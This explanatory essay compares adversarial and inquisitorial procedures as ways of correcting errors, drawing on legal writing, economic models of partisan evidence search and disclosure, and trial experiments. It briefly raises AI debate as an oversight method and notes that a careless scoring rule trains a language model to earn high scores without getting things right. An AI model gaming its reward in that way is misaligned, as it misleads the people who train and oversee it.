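# Adversarial argument as error correction in institutions and in AI oversight

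## What does adversarial argument correct, and what would automated judgment replace?

Adversarial argument tests a claim by giving somebody the job of attacking it. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer do this over a criminal charge, and an opposition party does it to a government's bill. Companies and armies appoint red teams to attack a plan or a system and find its weaknesses. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have applied the idea by having AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who could not easily work out the answer unaided. Part of the hope in all these settings is that an opponent with something to gain will find mistakes that a neutral checker would miss. Over the same years, governments and firms have handed many decisions to software that gives nobody a chance to argue, usually because it is faster and cheaper and sometimes because it is more accurate.

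Lawyers have quarrelled about the merits of contest for longest, and much of the vocabulary is theirs. In an adversarial procedure, opposed parties find and present the evidence and a separate judge decides. The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, called that judge "impartial and relatively passive". In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or a neutral official directs the search for evidence. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the Inquisition.)

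The difference is clearest in the treatment of witnesses. Mirjan Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) compares the two styles. Under adversarial procedure, each party calls its own witnesses, often goes over their accounts with them beforehand in the lawyer's office, and draws out whatever helps its case. The other side then tries to undermine their testimony. Under inquisitorial procedure, the witnesses belong to the court. The judge, who has already read a file summarising what each witness knows, asks for the story in the witness's own words and then puts most of the questions. The lawyers ask any remaining questions at the end, and a lawyer who coaches a witness comes close to committing a crime.

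Most real courts mix the two styles. Shari Seidman Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review* (1977), pointed out that European criminal courts also have an opposing prosecutor and defence lawyer who suggest most of the evidence, and that strong American judges sometimes step in and ask questions.

An advocate here is any participant who gains when their assigned side wins, whether or not that side is right. The judge is the person, panel or AI model that gives the verdict after the arguments. Automated judgment is a decision that software makes without a hearing in which opposing parties argue. Such software now includes language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers, arguments and verdicts. Developers then train these models further by scoring their outputs and adjusting them to produce high-scoring kinds of output more often,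 so a careless scoring rule yields a model that is good at earning high scores but not necessarily at getting things right.

### Finding a mistake, correcting it, and living with the result

People who praise adversarial procedure often credit it with several things at once. It may detect an error, meaning that somebody notices it and points it out. It may correct the error, so that the decision changes. And it may make the decision acceptable to the people it binds, including those who lose.

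A court can recognise a flaw in the law without being able to correct it, as happened in an English custody case of 1836 described in *Public Service Must Begin at Home* (Green and Pearce, 2009). A Mrs Greenhill began divorce proceedings after discovering that her husband had been living with another woman for more than a year, and he retaliated by demanding their three infant daughters. The court recognised that the mother had the stronger moral claim but found for the father because the precedents gave him the better legal right. His barrister, Thomas Talfourd, later became a member of Parliament and secured a statute to prevent such results.

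Whether people accept a procedure is separate from whether it is accurate, and researchers can measure acceptance without knowing who was right. Diamond and Zeisel reviewed experiments by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. In one, participants in a made-up case of business espionage went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and received a verdict. Both they and the onlookers favoured the adversarial trial. Students in France and Germany, whose courts work differently, preferred the adversarial form just as American and English students did. The reviewers found that impressive, and it is, but a defendant can be content with a trial that reached the wrong verdict. Freedman likewise defends the adversarial system mainly as a set of rights that protect the dignity of the individual against the state, rather than as a way to reach accurate verdicts.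 None of this shows whether adversarial argument leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected, which is the question here.

### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can err by accepting a false claim (false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (false rejection). Suppose a judge decides 100 claims, 70 true and 30 false, first alone and then again after listening to a critic whose task is to attack each one.

| | Judge alone | Judge with a critic |
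|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 15 | 6 |
| True claims rejected | 7 | 10 |
| Right decisions | 78 | 84 |

On balance the critic helps, reducing the number of mistakes from 22 to 16. But the judge now rejects at least three true claims that it would have accepted without the critic, because the critic made them look doubtful. And the six false claims that the judge still accepts may include some whose flaw the critic found but could not convince the judge of.

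Whether the critic is worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how many of the claims are false. In the example, the critic removes nine false acceptances and adds three false rejections, so anyone who thinks a false rejection is more than three times as bad as a false acceptance should do without the critic. The critic cuts the share of false claims that the judge accepts from a half to a fifth, and raises the share of true claims that the judge rejects from one in ten to one in seven. If those rates hold, a critic helps more when more of the claims are false, and causes more mistakes than he or she prevents when fewer than one claim in eight is false.

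A criminal trial tests the claim that the defendant is guilty, so false acceptance convicts an innocent person and false rejection frees a guilty one. Damaska warned against confusing the aim of finding the truth with the aim of distributing errors as a society prefers. A procedure that convicts fewer innocent people may or may not reach the truth more often overall, and a society's preference between the two errors depends on values other than finding the truth.

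### Mill, Fuller and Frank

John Stuart Mill made the general case for contesting opinions in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that everyone admits to being fallible, yet few people take precautions against it or suspect that an opinion they feel sure of might be mistaken. Absolute princes are especially prone to this because they are used to unlimited deference. People who sometimes hear their opinions disputed are better placed, but they still rely heavily on whatever everyone around them believes. Mill's remedy was to engage with opposing arguments: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Such a person may have good reasons, and nobody may have been able to refute them, but someone who cannot answer the opposing reasons, or has never heard them, has no ground for preferring either opinion.

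Mill had public discussion in mind, which has no verdict or deadline, so a bad idea can lose ground over fifty years. A court has to decide at the end of the trial, using only what the parties have presented. Justifying adversarial argument in court therefore requires a mechanism that can correct one judge's errors within days.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, offered one. He was the principal author of a 1958 report by the American bar and the country's law schools on the lawyer's role in the adversary system. Fuller worried about a human tendency, in words that Damaska quotes, "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar" what is not yet fully known. Someone who goes through the evidence alone soon recognizes a familiar pattern and labels the case. After that, evidence that fits the label makes a strong impression, and evidence against it gets less of his attention. Two advocates,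 each arguing for a different reading of the same facts, keep the case undecided until both have finished.

Damaska explained why a judge who investigates is more exposed to this than a judge who listens. Nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case, so the investigating judge must first read the file, which produces a tentative theory. The theory influences which questions the judge asks, and the judge may be more receptive to answers that fit it. Most judges know about this danger, which reduces it but does not remove it. A judge who only listens does not run the inquiry and can put off forming a theory. The account is plausible, but Damaska noted that much of it was intuition, even among psychologists. Experimenters have since tested Fuller's version of it.

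Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, had attacked the system before Fuller defended it. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he contrasted a "fight" theory of justice with a "truth" theory. A lawyer in a fight aims to win, so he has every reason to keep quiet about a document that would ruin his client's case and to make an honest but nervous opposing witness look like a liar. Frank compared the effect to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He conceded that zealous partisans sometimes bring in evidence that a dispassionate inquiry would have overlooked, but he objected to the harm that came with it. Marvin Frankel, another federal judge, argued similarly in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that the system ranks truth too low among its aims.

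Nobody has to cheat for Frank's objection to bite. Damaska assumed throughout that the lawyers behave ethically, and still found a good deal to worry about:

- Evidence that helps neither side's case has no use in the contest, so it may never come out, however relevant it is. Witnesses answer narrow questions and have little room to volunteer it.
- A witness who prepares with a lawyer may fill gaps in memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later recall the additions as things he saw.
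- Cross-examination can make reliable testimony look shaky as easily as it exposes a lie.
- A juror who needs one particular fact in order to understand the case often has no way to ask for it in time.

Fuller and Frank disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests. Fuller was talking about the judge's mind, and Frank about the evidence that reaches it. A trial can properly keep a judge undecided for a week even though both lawyers have left out some of the facts. For the hundred claims, Fuller gives a reason why false acceptances might fall from 15 to 6, and Frank gives a reason why false rejections might rise from 7 to 10. Argument alone can't establish the size of either effect.

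### What goes when the hearing goes

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, also asked what distinguishes a court from others who hand down rulings, such as a baseball umpire or a judge of livestock at an agricultural fair. Both should be impartial, and both may be very good at the job. The livestock judge may let a farmer speak about his cow, but his role does not oblige him to listen. A court, by contrast, exists within a framework that assures the parties a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Fuller thought that because the parties take part only in this way, a decision that does not even claim to rest on reason turns the whole proceeding into a farce.

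On this account, automated judgment resembles the judgment of a livestock judge. It can be impartial and correct, but it doesn't guarantee the parties a hearing, so it also lacks advocates who prepare for one.

That may be a small loss. Suppose a program decides the same hundred claims with no critic and gets 88 right. It makes 12 mistakes, compared with 16 for the judge and critic together, and runs cheaply enough to handle claims too small to pay for a lawyer. Often the alternative to the program is no hearing at all, since, as Diamond and Zeisel remarked, the overwhelming majority of legal disputes settle before trial. There are also errors that two opposed parties cannot correct. Fuller imagined a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, when nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others on the line. Building underpasses along the whole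 line might lead to more deaths, for example through blasting accidents, than relying on the familiar warning signs. A suit between one injured person and one railway is poorly suited to discovering that. Fuller called such problems polycentric, meaning that every part of the answer affects every other part, and he thought courts were the wrong bodies to solve them. He did not have software in mind as the alternative, but a system that considers all the crossings together could in principle catch a mistake that neither lawyer had reason to raise.

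The opposing case starts with the figure of 12, which is available only because the example stipulates which claims are true. In real cases, somebody has to find out, and Damaska thought this a formidable problem for any attempt to measure the accuracy of courts. A defence lawyer is paid to look for the mistake in a particular case. If the program has replaced the hearing, the person it has wronged still has a motive to look, but may lack training, access to the evidence and an assured place to bring what he finds.

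Adversarial argument can also prevent errors that would not show up in a count of verdicts. Freedman cites an example from the legal scholar John Mitchell. In one community, defence lawyers in drug cases repeatedly pointed out that the prosecution's only evidence was the word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their drug purchases with hidden transmitters and marked money. In another instance, defendants were acquitted because investigators had not dusted for fingerprints. The arguments made in those trials later benefited a man tentatively identified as a robber, who never stood trial because the prints on the cash drawer were not his.

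Freedman's contrasting example is Ma Rongjie, the lawyer who represented Mao Zedong's widow at the trial of the "Gang of Four". Ma and his colleagues carried out no investigation, cross-examined no prosecution witness and never met their clients. Ma explained that this was unnecessary because the police and prosecutors had worked on the case for a very long time and had thrown away the evidence that "wasn't true". Freedman is an advocate of the adversary system and his examples are anecdotes, this one from a political trial whose outcome was hardly in doubt. A well-tested program in a benefits office is very different from such a trial, but Ma's reasoning is familiar. He assumed that nobody needs to challenge a conclusion that careful people have already checked.

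The most important measure is therefore the residual error, the share of decisions still wrong after all challenges and appeals are finished. If the program continues to make 12 mistakes, fewer people suffer a wrong decision than under the contested procedure, and a defender of that procedure has to justify the four extra mistakes to the people who suffer them. If the mistakes rise to 20 because the claims have changed since anyone last tested the program, the increase will be discovered only if somebody has a reason to look for it and the means to prove it. The new arrangement may have removed the people who had both.

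## Why might two partisans find more than one neutral investigator?

Since the 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of what makes people search for evidence and reveal it. In most of them, the judge wants the right decision, the parties want only to win, and everyone knows everyone else's motives. But the models give different answers on whether two advocates beat one neutral investigator, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about who holds the evidence at the start and what it costs to find, show, hide or fake it.

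### When both sides already know the facts

The argument starts with *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), in which Paul Milgrom and John Roberts model two parties with opposed interests who know everything relevant to a decision. The parties may withhold information but cannot lie, because the judge can verify whatever they produce. According to the summary in *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002), competition between the two brings out all the relevant information, even though each conceals whatever damages its own case. Any fact that hurts one side helps the other, so one of them has a reason to disclose it. For example, if a surveyor's report shows that a man's garden wall stands on his neighbour's land, he will withhold the report, but the neighbour also has a copy and will produce it.

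A shrewd judge might not need the second party. Suppose a seller can prove a car's quality, from 1 to 10, with a certificate. The seller of a 10 shows it. A buyer who sees no certificate then knows that the car is a 9 at best, so the seller of a 9 shows the certificate too, and so on until a missing certificate can only mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the buyer follows this reasoning to the end and is sure that the seller has a certificate. Milgrom and Roberts therefore distinguished a sophisticated judge, who draws conclusions from what a party withholds, from an unsophisticated one, who learns only what somebody tells him. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) point out in *Sequential Advocacy* that opposed parties help the unsophisticated judge by making it more likely that one of them will disclose the information.

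The result also holds in more general settings, as long as disclosure is free and honest. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), a party may disclose precise evidence, vague evidence or none. Adding an opponent never leaves the judge worse off, because a party who is about to lose wrongly can prove the truth. But total welfare, which includes the parties' interests as well as the judge's, can fall.

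All this takes for granted that both sides have the surveyor's report. In most disputes somebody first has to go and look for it.

### Paying people to search

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to search for evidence. Beniers and his co-authors restate the model and apply it to government budgets. A prime minister, acting as judge, must raise a ministry's budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be good reasons for a rise, for a cut, for both or for neither. If there are both, they cancel out and the budget should stay the same. Searching for either kind of reason takes effort K and produces proof with probability x. Nobody can forge or conceal proof. Contracts can tie pay only to the final decision, because an outsider could not verify how hard anyone worked or what the evidence amounted to.

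Suppose each search for reasons succeeds with probability x = 0.4, as it would if good reasons existed half the time and a search found them eight times in ten. The prime minister hires one neutral investigator and promises him a prize if the budget changes in either direction. If the investigator looks only for reasons to raise the budget, he wins with probability 0.4. If he also looks for reasons to cut it, he wins when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search costs him K but raises his chance of winning by only 0.08, because it turns a failure into a success with probability 0.24 and a success into a failure with probability 0.16. He will therefore do both searches only if the prize is at least K/0.08, or 12.5K. At that prize, his expected pay is 0.48 × 12.5K = 6K for work that costs him 2K.

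Now suppose the prime minister hires two people and promises one a prize for a rise and the other a prize for a cut. The advocate of a rise wins when she finds proof and her opponent does not, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A prize of K/0.24, about 4.2K, is enough to make her search. On average, she and her opponent each receive K, which is what the effort costs them, so the prime minister gets both searches for 2K. The prize matches Beniers and colleagues' general formula, K/[x(1 − x)].

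| Chance that a search succeeds (x) | Expected pay, one investigator | Expected pay, two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25K | 2K |
| 0.2 | 2.67K | 2K |
| 0.3 | 3.5K | 2K |
| 0.4 | 6K | 2K |
| 0.5 or more | no prize is large enough | 2K |

When proof is rare, the neutral investigator costs hardly more than the advocates, because his second search seldom undoes the success of his first. Once x reaches 0.5, the second search destroys a winning result at least as often as it creates one, and no prize will persuade him to do it. The example slightly understates the difficulty of motivating him, because it assumes that he chooses both searches in advance. If he could search one side first and then decide whether to go on, he would stop after a success, since further work could only lose him the prize.

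Without a search for reasons to cut the budget, the prime minister makes more mistakes. In 100 such cases, an investigator who looks only for reasons to raise the budget finds them in 40. In 20 of those 40, there are also good reasons for a cut. If the prime minister grants all 40 rises, 20 of them are false acceptances, and an advocate for the cut would have caught 16 of those.

The argument assumes that an investigator responds only to money and that the employer cannot simply pay for evidence. If the prime minister could watch the work and pay K per search, one honest official would also do the job for 2K. According to the abstract of *Partisan Advocates*, partisans remain cheaper than impartial agents even when pay can depend on the information they provide. The model leaves out curiosity and professional pride, which presumably explain a good deal of what salaried investigators do.

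Beniers and his co-authors gave the advocates two periods to search in, which also complicates the bargain. With the numbers above, a second attempt after a failed first one succeeds with probability 0.13 instead of 0.40, since the failure suggests there is nothing to find. An advocate also needs a reason to continue after her opponent has found something, when the best she can achieve is to keep the budget unchanged. So the prime minister has to reward an unchanged budget too, and sometimes pays advocates who did nothing. Each advocate can then expect 5.9K more than her effort is worth. Taking turns reduces this surplus, because the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first has found. If each side gets one period, the surplus disappears, but each side makes only one attempt. If each side gets two, the search is as thorough as before but takes twice as long, and each advocate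 still keeps a surplus of about 2K. Most European countries do run their budget rounds in turns, with the spending ministries arguing for more money and the finance ministry then arguing for less.

Iossa and Palumbo made the opposite assumption about effort, that nobody needs encouragement to search. Their neutral investigator looks twice and reports whatever he finds. Their two partisans look once each, and each hides anything that would help the other side. If each look reveals the truth with probability 0.4, the investigator reports it in 64 per cent of cases and the partisans in only 40, because a partisan who finds that the truth favours the other side keeps quiet. The partisans' whole advantage in *Advocates* came from prompting a search that would otherwise not have happened, so when the search happens anyway, concealment only loses information.

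Iossa and Palumbo found that distrust of the judge can reverse this. Suppose some judges are biased and a losing party can appeal. A party who knows its opponent hides evidence has more reason to look for proof that the judge decided wrongly. Partisans therefore watch a judge with wide discretion more closely than they would if a neutral official had supplied the evidence.

### What a judge can learn from silence

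Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argued that a judge can learn a good deal even when neither side produces anything useful, as often happens. He compared two self-interested parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better because the judge can allocate the burden of proof, deciding in advance which side loses if neither proves anything.

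For example, an insurer and a customer might dispute a fact that is equally likely to favour either. The insurer keeps full records and has conclusive proof 90 per cent of the time, whichever side the fact favours. The customer has it 20 per cent of the time. Each shows only proof that helps their own case. If the fact favours the insurer, both are silent only when the insurer has no proof, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If it favours the customer, both are silent 80 per cent of the time. When both are silent, the odds are therefore eight to one that the customer is right, so the judge should put the burden of proof on the insurer.

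With that rule the judge decides 95 cases in 100 correctly. A neutral investigator who finds proof 55 per cent of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, and otherwise tosses a coin gets between 77 and 78 right. A judge who puts the burden on the customer gets only 60. In this simplified example the whole gain comes from the imbalance between the parties, and the judge has to know which of them is better informed. If both had proof 55 per cent of the time, the judge would learn nothing from their silence and would decide exactly as many cases correctly as the investigator.

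Shin's comparison has drawn two main objections. One is that he compared two pieces of information with one. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, remarked that this partly drives his result, since two signals are better than one, other things being equal. The other is that parties may lie, whereas Shin assumed they can withhold evidence but not misrepresent it. He conceded that "potential violations of the verifiability assumption" would limit his findings. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), where parties can misreport, there is always some combination of conditions under which the judge learns more from the inquisitorial procedure.

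Hay and Spier (1997) showed that a well-placed burden of proof can also minimise what the parties spend on gathering evidence. Demougin and Fluet treated the burden as a way to coordinate the parties when a passive court might otherwise reach a poor outcome, and found that a more active court does not need it.

### How an opponent can weaken a search

In *Advocates* the judge sets the prizes, but real litigants and lobbyists usually have their own stake in the outcome, whose size the judge doesn't control. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that each such expert searches less when another joins. The loss can be large enough that the judge would do better with a single biased expert, even if the additional one is biased in the opposite direction.

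Xu and Suen had earlier worked out a simpler version, which can be illustrated with numbers. A party wants the judge to believe a claim that starts with a probability of 0.5. If the party searches, it finds evidence 60 per cent of the time, and that evidence points the right way nine times in ten. In 100 cases, it finds favourable evidence in 30 and shows it, which raises the judge's belief to 0.9. In another 30, it finds unfavourable evidence, which would lower the belief to 0.1, and hides it. In the remaining 40, it finds nothing. The party is therefore silent in 70 cases, and the judge cannot tell whether it found nothing or is hiding something. The judge's belief should then be the average over all 70 cases, about 0.33.

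That suspicion makes the party search. If it doesn't look, it has nothing to show, and the judge assumes it is probably hiding something. If a rule forced the party to reveal everything it found, good and bad finds would balance, and the judge's belief would average 0.5 with or without a search. The party would then have no reason to make the effort, so letting it hide bad finds encourages it to investigate.

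Adding an opponent who searches equally well and wants the judge to reject the claim reduces the party's incentive to search. If the party never looked, the opponent produces evidence against the claim in three cases out of ten, and the judge's belief falls to 0.05. In the other seven the opponent is silent too, which suggests that there was little to hide, and the belief returns to 0.50. The average is now 0.37 instead of 0.33, so the party loses less by not searching. Hiding bad evidence also helps the party less, because the opponent is then more likely to have found other evidence against the claim. Leaving aside any penalty for hiding, the party's average gain from finding evidence drops from 0.29 to 0.22.

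The judge still hears from two searchers instead of one, so the net effect can leave the judge better or worse off. In the cases Xu and Suen computed, two opposed parties served the judge better than one when search costs were very low or very high, and one party did better in between. Two parties on the same side searched even less than two opponents, so opposition kept some advantage over agreement even where a single party would have been best.

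Two assumptions in these models limit where the result applies. First, each party finds its own evidence independently. If both searched the same records, one could reveal what the other had hidden, as in Milgrom and Roberts. Second, a party's payoff rises linearly with the judge's belief, an assumption that Kartik and colleagues acknowledged plays a key role. It fits a company whose share price follows public opinion better than it fits a defendant who is either convicted or acquitted.

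Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) returned to the problem in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, this time for parties who already have their evidence. They found that the effect of an opponent depends on whether showing evidence or hiding it is expensive. If neither costs anything, each party discloses what it would have disclosed alone. If disclosure is expensive, because lawyers must sort through documents or a firm would give away a trade secret, a party with moderately good evidence may keep it back, expecting the other side's messages to correct some of the judge's suspicion anyway. Each side then discloses less than it would without an opponent, and the judge can end up worse off hearing both sides than hearing only one.

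Penalties for concealment have the reverse effect. A party that hides bad evidence expects the opponent's messages to move the judge towards the truth anyway, so concealment seems less worth the penalty. In this case, an additional party always helps the judge. The American road safety regulator imposed such a penalty in January 2015, when it fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

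Punishing concealment more harshly may not help courts. In Xu and Suen's model, a higher penalty makes parties search less, and the judge, knowing this, becomes less suspicious of silence. If costs rise with the square of effort, the penalty even makes parties more likely to hide bad evidence once they find it. The law professor Matthew Stephenson (2011) makes the general point in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that rules that make the best use of existing information often weaken the incentive to gather more, and that lawmakers usually have to pursue both aims with the same crude tools.

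### Exaggeration, waste and cross-examination

Gordon Tullock, an economist who wrote about trials in the 1970s and 1980s, thought that adversarial procedure wasted money. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) summarises the criticism as needless duplication and a costly overproduction of misleading information. In a simple model, two sides compete for $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each side does best to spend $25,000 when the other does the same. Together they spend half the stake, and their odds are even, as they would have been if neither had spent anything.

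Spending in that contest increases a party's influence but gives the judge no information, and the judge never considers why one side is spending so much. Emons and Fluet model a judge who does draw inferences from the parties' behavior. In their model, both parties know the true damages, presenting a case has a fixed cost, and distorting the truth costs more the further a party departs from it. If expected damages are 100 and the fixed cost is 2, neither party finds it worth testifying when the true figure is between 98 and 102, and the judge awards 100. If the true figure is 110, the plaintiff testifies and claims almost 111. The judge expects the exaggeration, subtracts it and awards 110. The defendant stays silent, as one party always does when the other testifies.

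So the lies mislead nobody, but the money spent on them is still wasted, and small errors remain when nobody testifies. In the inquisitorial procedure, the judge decides whether to hear one party, both or neither. If the judge summons both, each exaggerates half as much as a single party would, because the judge gives each story less weight, but the fixed cost doubles. Emons and Fluet found the inquisitorial procedure better when accuracy matters either very little or a great deal. The adversarial procedure can do better between those extremes, because parties then speak up mainly when the truth is far from what the judge expected. They added that a judge who could choose between summoning the parties and leaving the decision to them would get the advantages of both procedures.

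Evidence can be biased without anyone lying. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with an inquisitorial court that averages the whole sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and neither procedure is better in every case.

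Cross-examination is the adversary system's remedy for concealment. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Marvin Frankel, like Jerome Frank before him, objected that a skilful cross-examiner will make a truthful witness look like a liar. In Fluet and Lanzi's model (*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, 2026), both views can be right. A plaintiff may have found one document, which points the right way 70 per cent of the time, or that document and a second item that settles the matter. A plaintiff who has both may show the favourable document and hide the decisive item. The defendant's lawyer can ask questions that trip up plaintiffs who are hiding evidence more often than honest ones.

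The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail, so he chooses the harshest questioning that will still persuade the judge. In the main example, this questioning catches 85 per cent of the hiders but also 44 per cent of the honest plaintiffs. For any given evidence, it replaces wrongful wins for plaintiffs with an equal number of wrongful losses, so the total number of errors does not fall. Both sides then search less for evidence, because the plaintiff expects to lose more often even with good evidence and the defendant can rely on questioning instead.

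| | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail questioning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | none | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination, then redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 77.4% |

In redirect, the plaintiff's own lawyer asks the follow-up questions that the opponent avoided. This rescues most of the honest plaintiffs and, in this example, lifts accuracy slightly above the level without any questioning. This gain depends on the kind of questioning. When Fluet and Lanzi assumed questions whose answers more often suggest concealment, accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent with cross-examination alone and recovered only to 76.0 per cent with redirect. The economists chose the parameters behind these figures, so the results show what can happen, not how often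 it does. The model also implies that a judge who could ask the same questions would extract the same information as the two lawyers together, so an inquisitorial judge could provide the safeguard if she had the time and knew what to ask.

### What the advantage depends on

The formal case for two partisans over one neutral investigator needs most of the following conditions.

- The neutral investigator would not search both sides thoroughly out of duty, and nobody can observe and reward the effort directly.
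- Evidence on each side is reasonably easy to find. When it is rare, a neutral investigator costs almost the same.
- Parties cannot forge evidence, or the judge knows their incentives well enough to discount what they say.
- Each side has a fair chance of obtaining what the other hides. Opponents who draw on separate evidence may both search less.
- The judge knows which party is better informed and interprets silence accordingly.
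- Showing evidence is cheap. Hiding it carries some penalty, but not one so heavy that the parties stop looking.
- Somebody can repair the damage when hostile questioning makes an honest account look false.
- The decision is important enough to justify paying two sides to prepare for it.

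## Do adversarial trials get the facts right more often?

Since the early 1970s, researchers have staged parts of trials in the laboratory, where they control the facts and can count how many reach the judge. Each experiment tests one part of the procedure, and the results are mixed. Opposing parties reduce the bias of a judge who expects guilt from the start, and they bring out a hidden fact when somebody already suspects it. The experiments have not shown that opposing parties find more facts than neutral investigators do.

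### A judge who already expects guilt

Thibaut and Walker began with Fuller's claim that two advocates stop a judge from deciding too early. In 1972, with their graduate student Allan Lind, they published an experiment that Damaska later criticised at length. College students had to decide whether a man who responded with force to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. The experimenters wrote 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that he had and 25 that he had not. Half the students first heard about similar cases in which the violence was mostly unlawful, so that they would expect guilt.

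In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 statements that helped their side. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all 50, still sorted into two groups. The format had no reliable effect on the verdicts of students with no prior expectation, but students who expected guilt convicted more often after hearing one presenter than after hearing two. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that listeners discount what a partisan tells them, but trust a single presenter to be balanced and so listen less critically.

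Damaska accepted these findings but denied that they had anything to do with truth. Nobody testified, and the students took all fifty statements as correct, so the experiment resembled closing arguments, which are adversarial in continental courts too. The supposedly inquisitorial judges asked no questions. With 25 facts on each side, the case also had no right answer, and the students who resisted their expectation of guilt may have been the ones who got it wrong.

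The experiment therefore shows only that, in a close case, two opposed speakers summing up established facts restrain a judge's inclination to convict more than one speaker does. Damaska thought even this effect might vanish if the judges had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The experiment still supports Fuller, but resisting an expectation brings a judge closer to the truth only if the expectation was misleading.

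### What partisans look for and what they pass on

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead of the judge. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a similar case. In the case, Adams and Zemp, two friends who gamble together, meet in a tavern to talk things over. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

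The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case. They paid in points, which they believed would affect their earnings, and each additional fact cost more than the one before. Then they chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on whether the verdict favoured their client. The other half were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student also knew which kind of opponent they faced. The experimenters arranged for a quarter, a half or three quarters of the facts each student found to favour that student's side.

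| Facts in the student's favour | Neutral student, neutral opponent | Neutral student, partisan opponent | Partisan, neutral opponent | Partisan, partisan opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 bought | 21.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| 75% | 23.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

Partisan students reliably searched harder than neutral ones only when the facts were against them. Lind and colleagues reasoned that neutral students could stop once they felt confident about what had happened. Partisans with a good case could stop at about the same point, but those with a bad case had to keep buying evidence until they had enough to argue with.

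Partisan students passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly what they had found. The judge would have received between 18 and 20 distinct facts from a pair of students whether both were partisan, both were neutral, or one was partisan and the other neutral, with no reliable difference. This does not support Freedman's 1970 claim that partisan investigation makes it most likely that all the relevant facts will come out.

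The balance of those facts did change. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the percentage of facts favouring one party. Where only one student was a partisan, that party is the partisan's client.

| What the students found | What two neutral students passed on | What one partisan and one neutral student passed on | What two partisans passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
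| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

Differences in effort account for nearly all of the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. The partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 6.9 helped. The partisan with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 12.8 helped. If each passes on only the helpful ones, 35 per cent of the facts the judge hears favour the weaker side.

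Lind and colleagues saw this as a correction for what they called sampling error, meaning that the facts the lawyers find may not represent all the facts. Suppose the complete set of facts about the fight is evenly balanced, but the lawyers find a set that runs 25–75 against Adams. By passing on 36–64, they bring the judge 11 points closer to the true balance. But if the complete set also runs 25–75 against Adams, passing on 36–64 takes the judge 11 points away from it. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that when the sample is accurate, the judge never sees the full strength of the better case.

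Which of these happens more often depends largely on how much evidence the lawyers have and how it was gathered. Suppose they have found four facts at random, and one helps Adams. That would happen 25 per cent of the time if half of all the facts helped him, and 42 per cent of the time if only a quarter did, so bad luck is a serious possibility. If they have found twenty facts and five help him, the figures are 1.5 and 20 per cent, and the sample is probably about right. The weaker side's extra effort is therefore most useful when evidence is scarce, or when whoever collected it searched only for evidence favouring one side, as the police may do once they have a suspect.

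The pairs with only one partisan resemble a court in which the defence lawyer fights for the client and the prosecutor has a duty to the truth, roughly as in Germany. The balance always moved towards the partisan's client, even when that side was already ahead, as when 75–25 became 88–12. Lind and colleagues thought this arrangement would suit a society that wanted to give criminal defendants a constant advantage. Two partisans instead help whichever side is behind, which may be the prosecution.

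No judge decided anything in this experiment, so it shows what information would reach a court but not what the court would conclude from it. A judge who knew how partisans behave could interpret 36–64 as 25–75, which would remove both the distortion and the correction.

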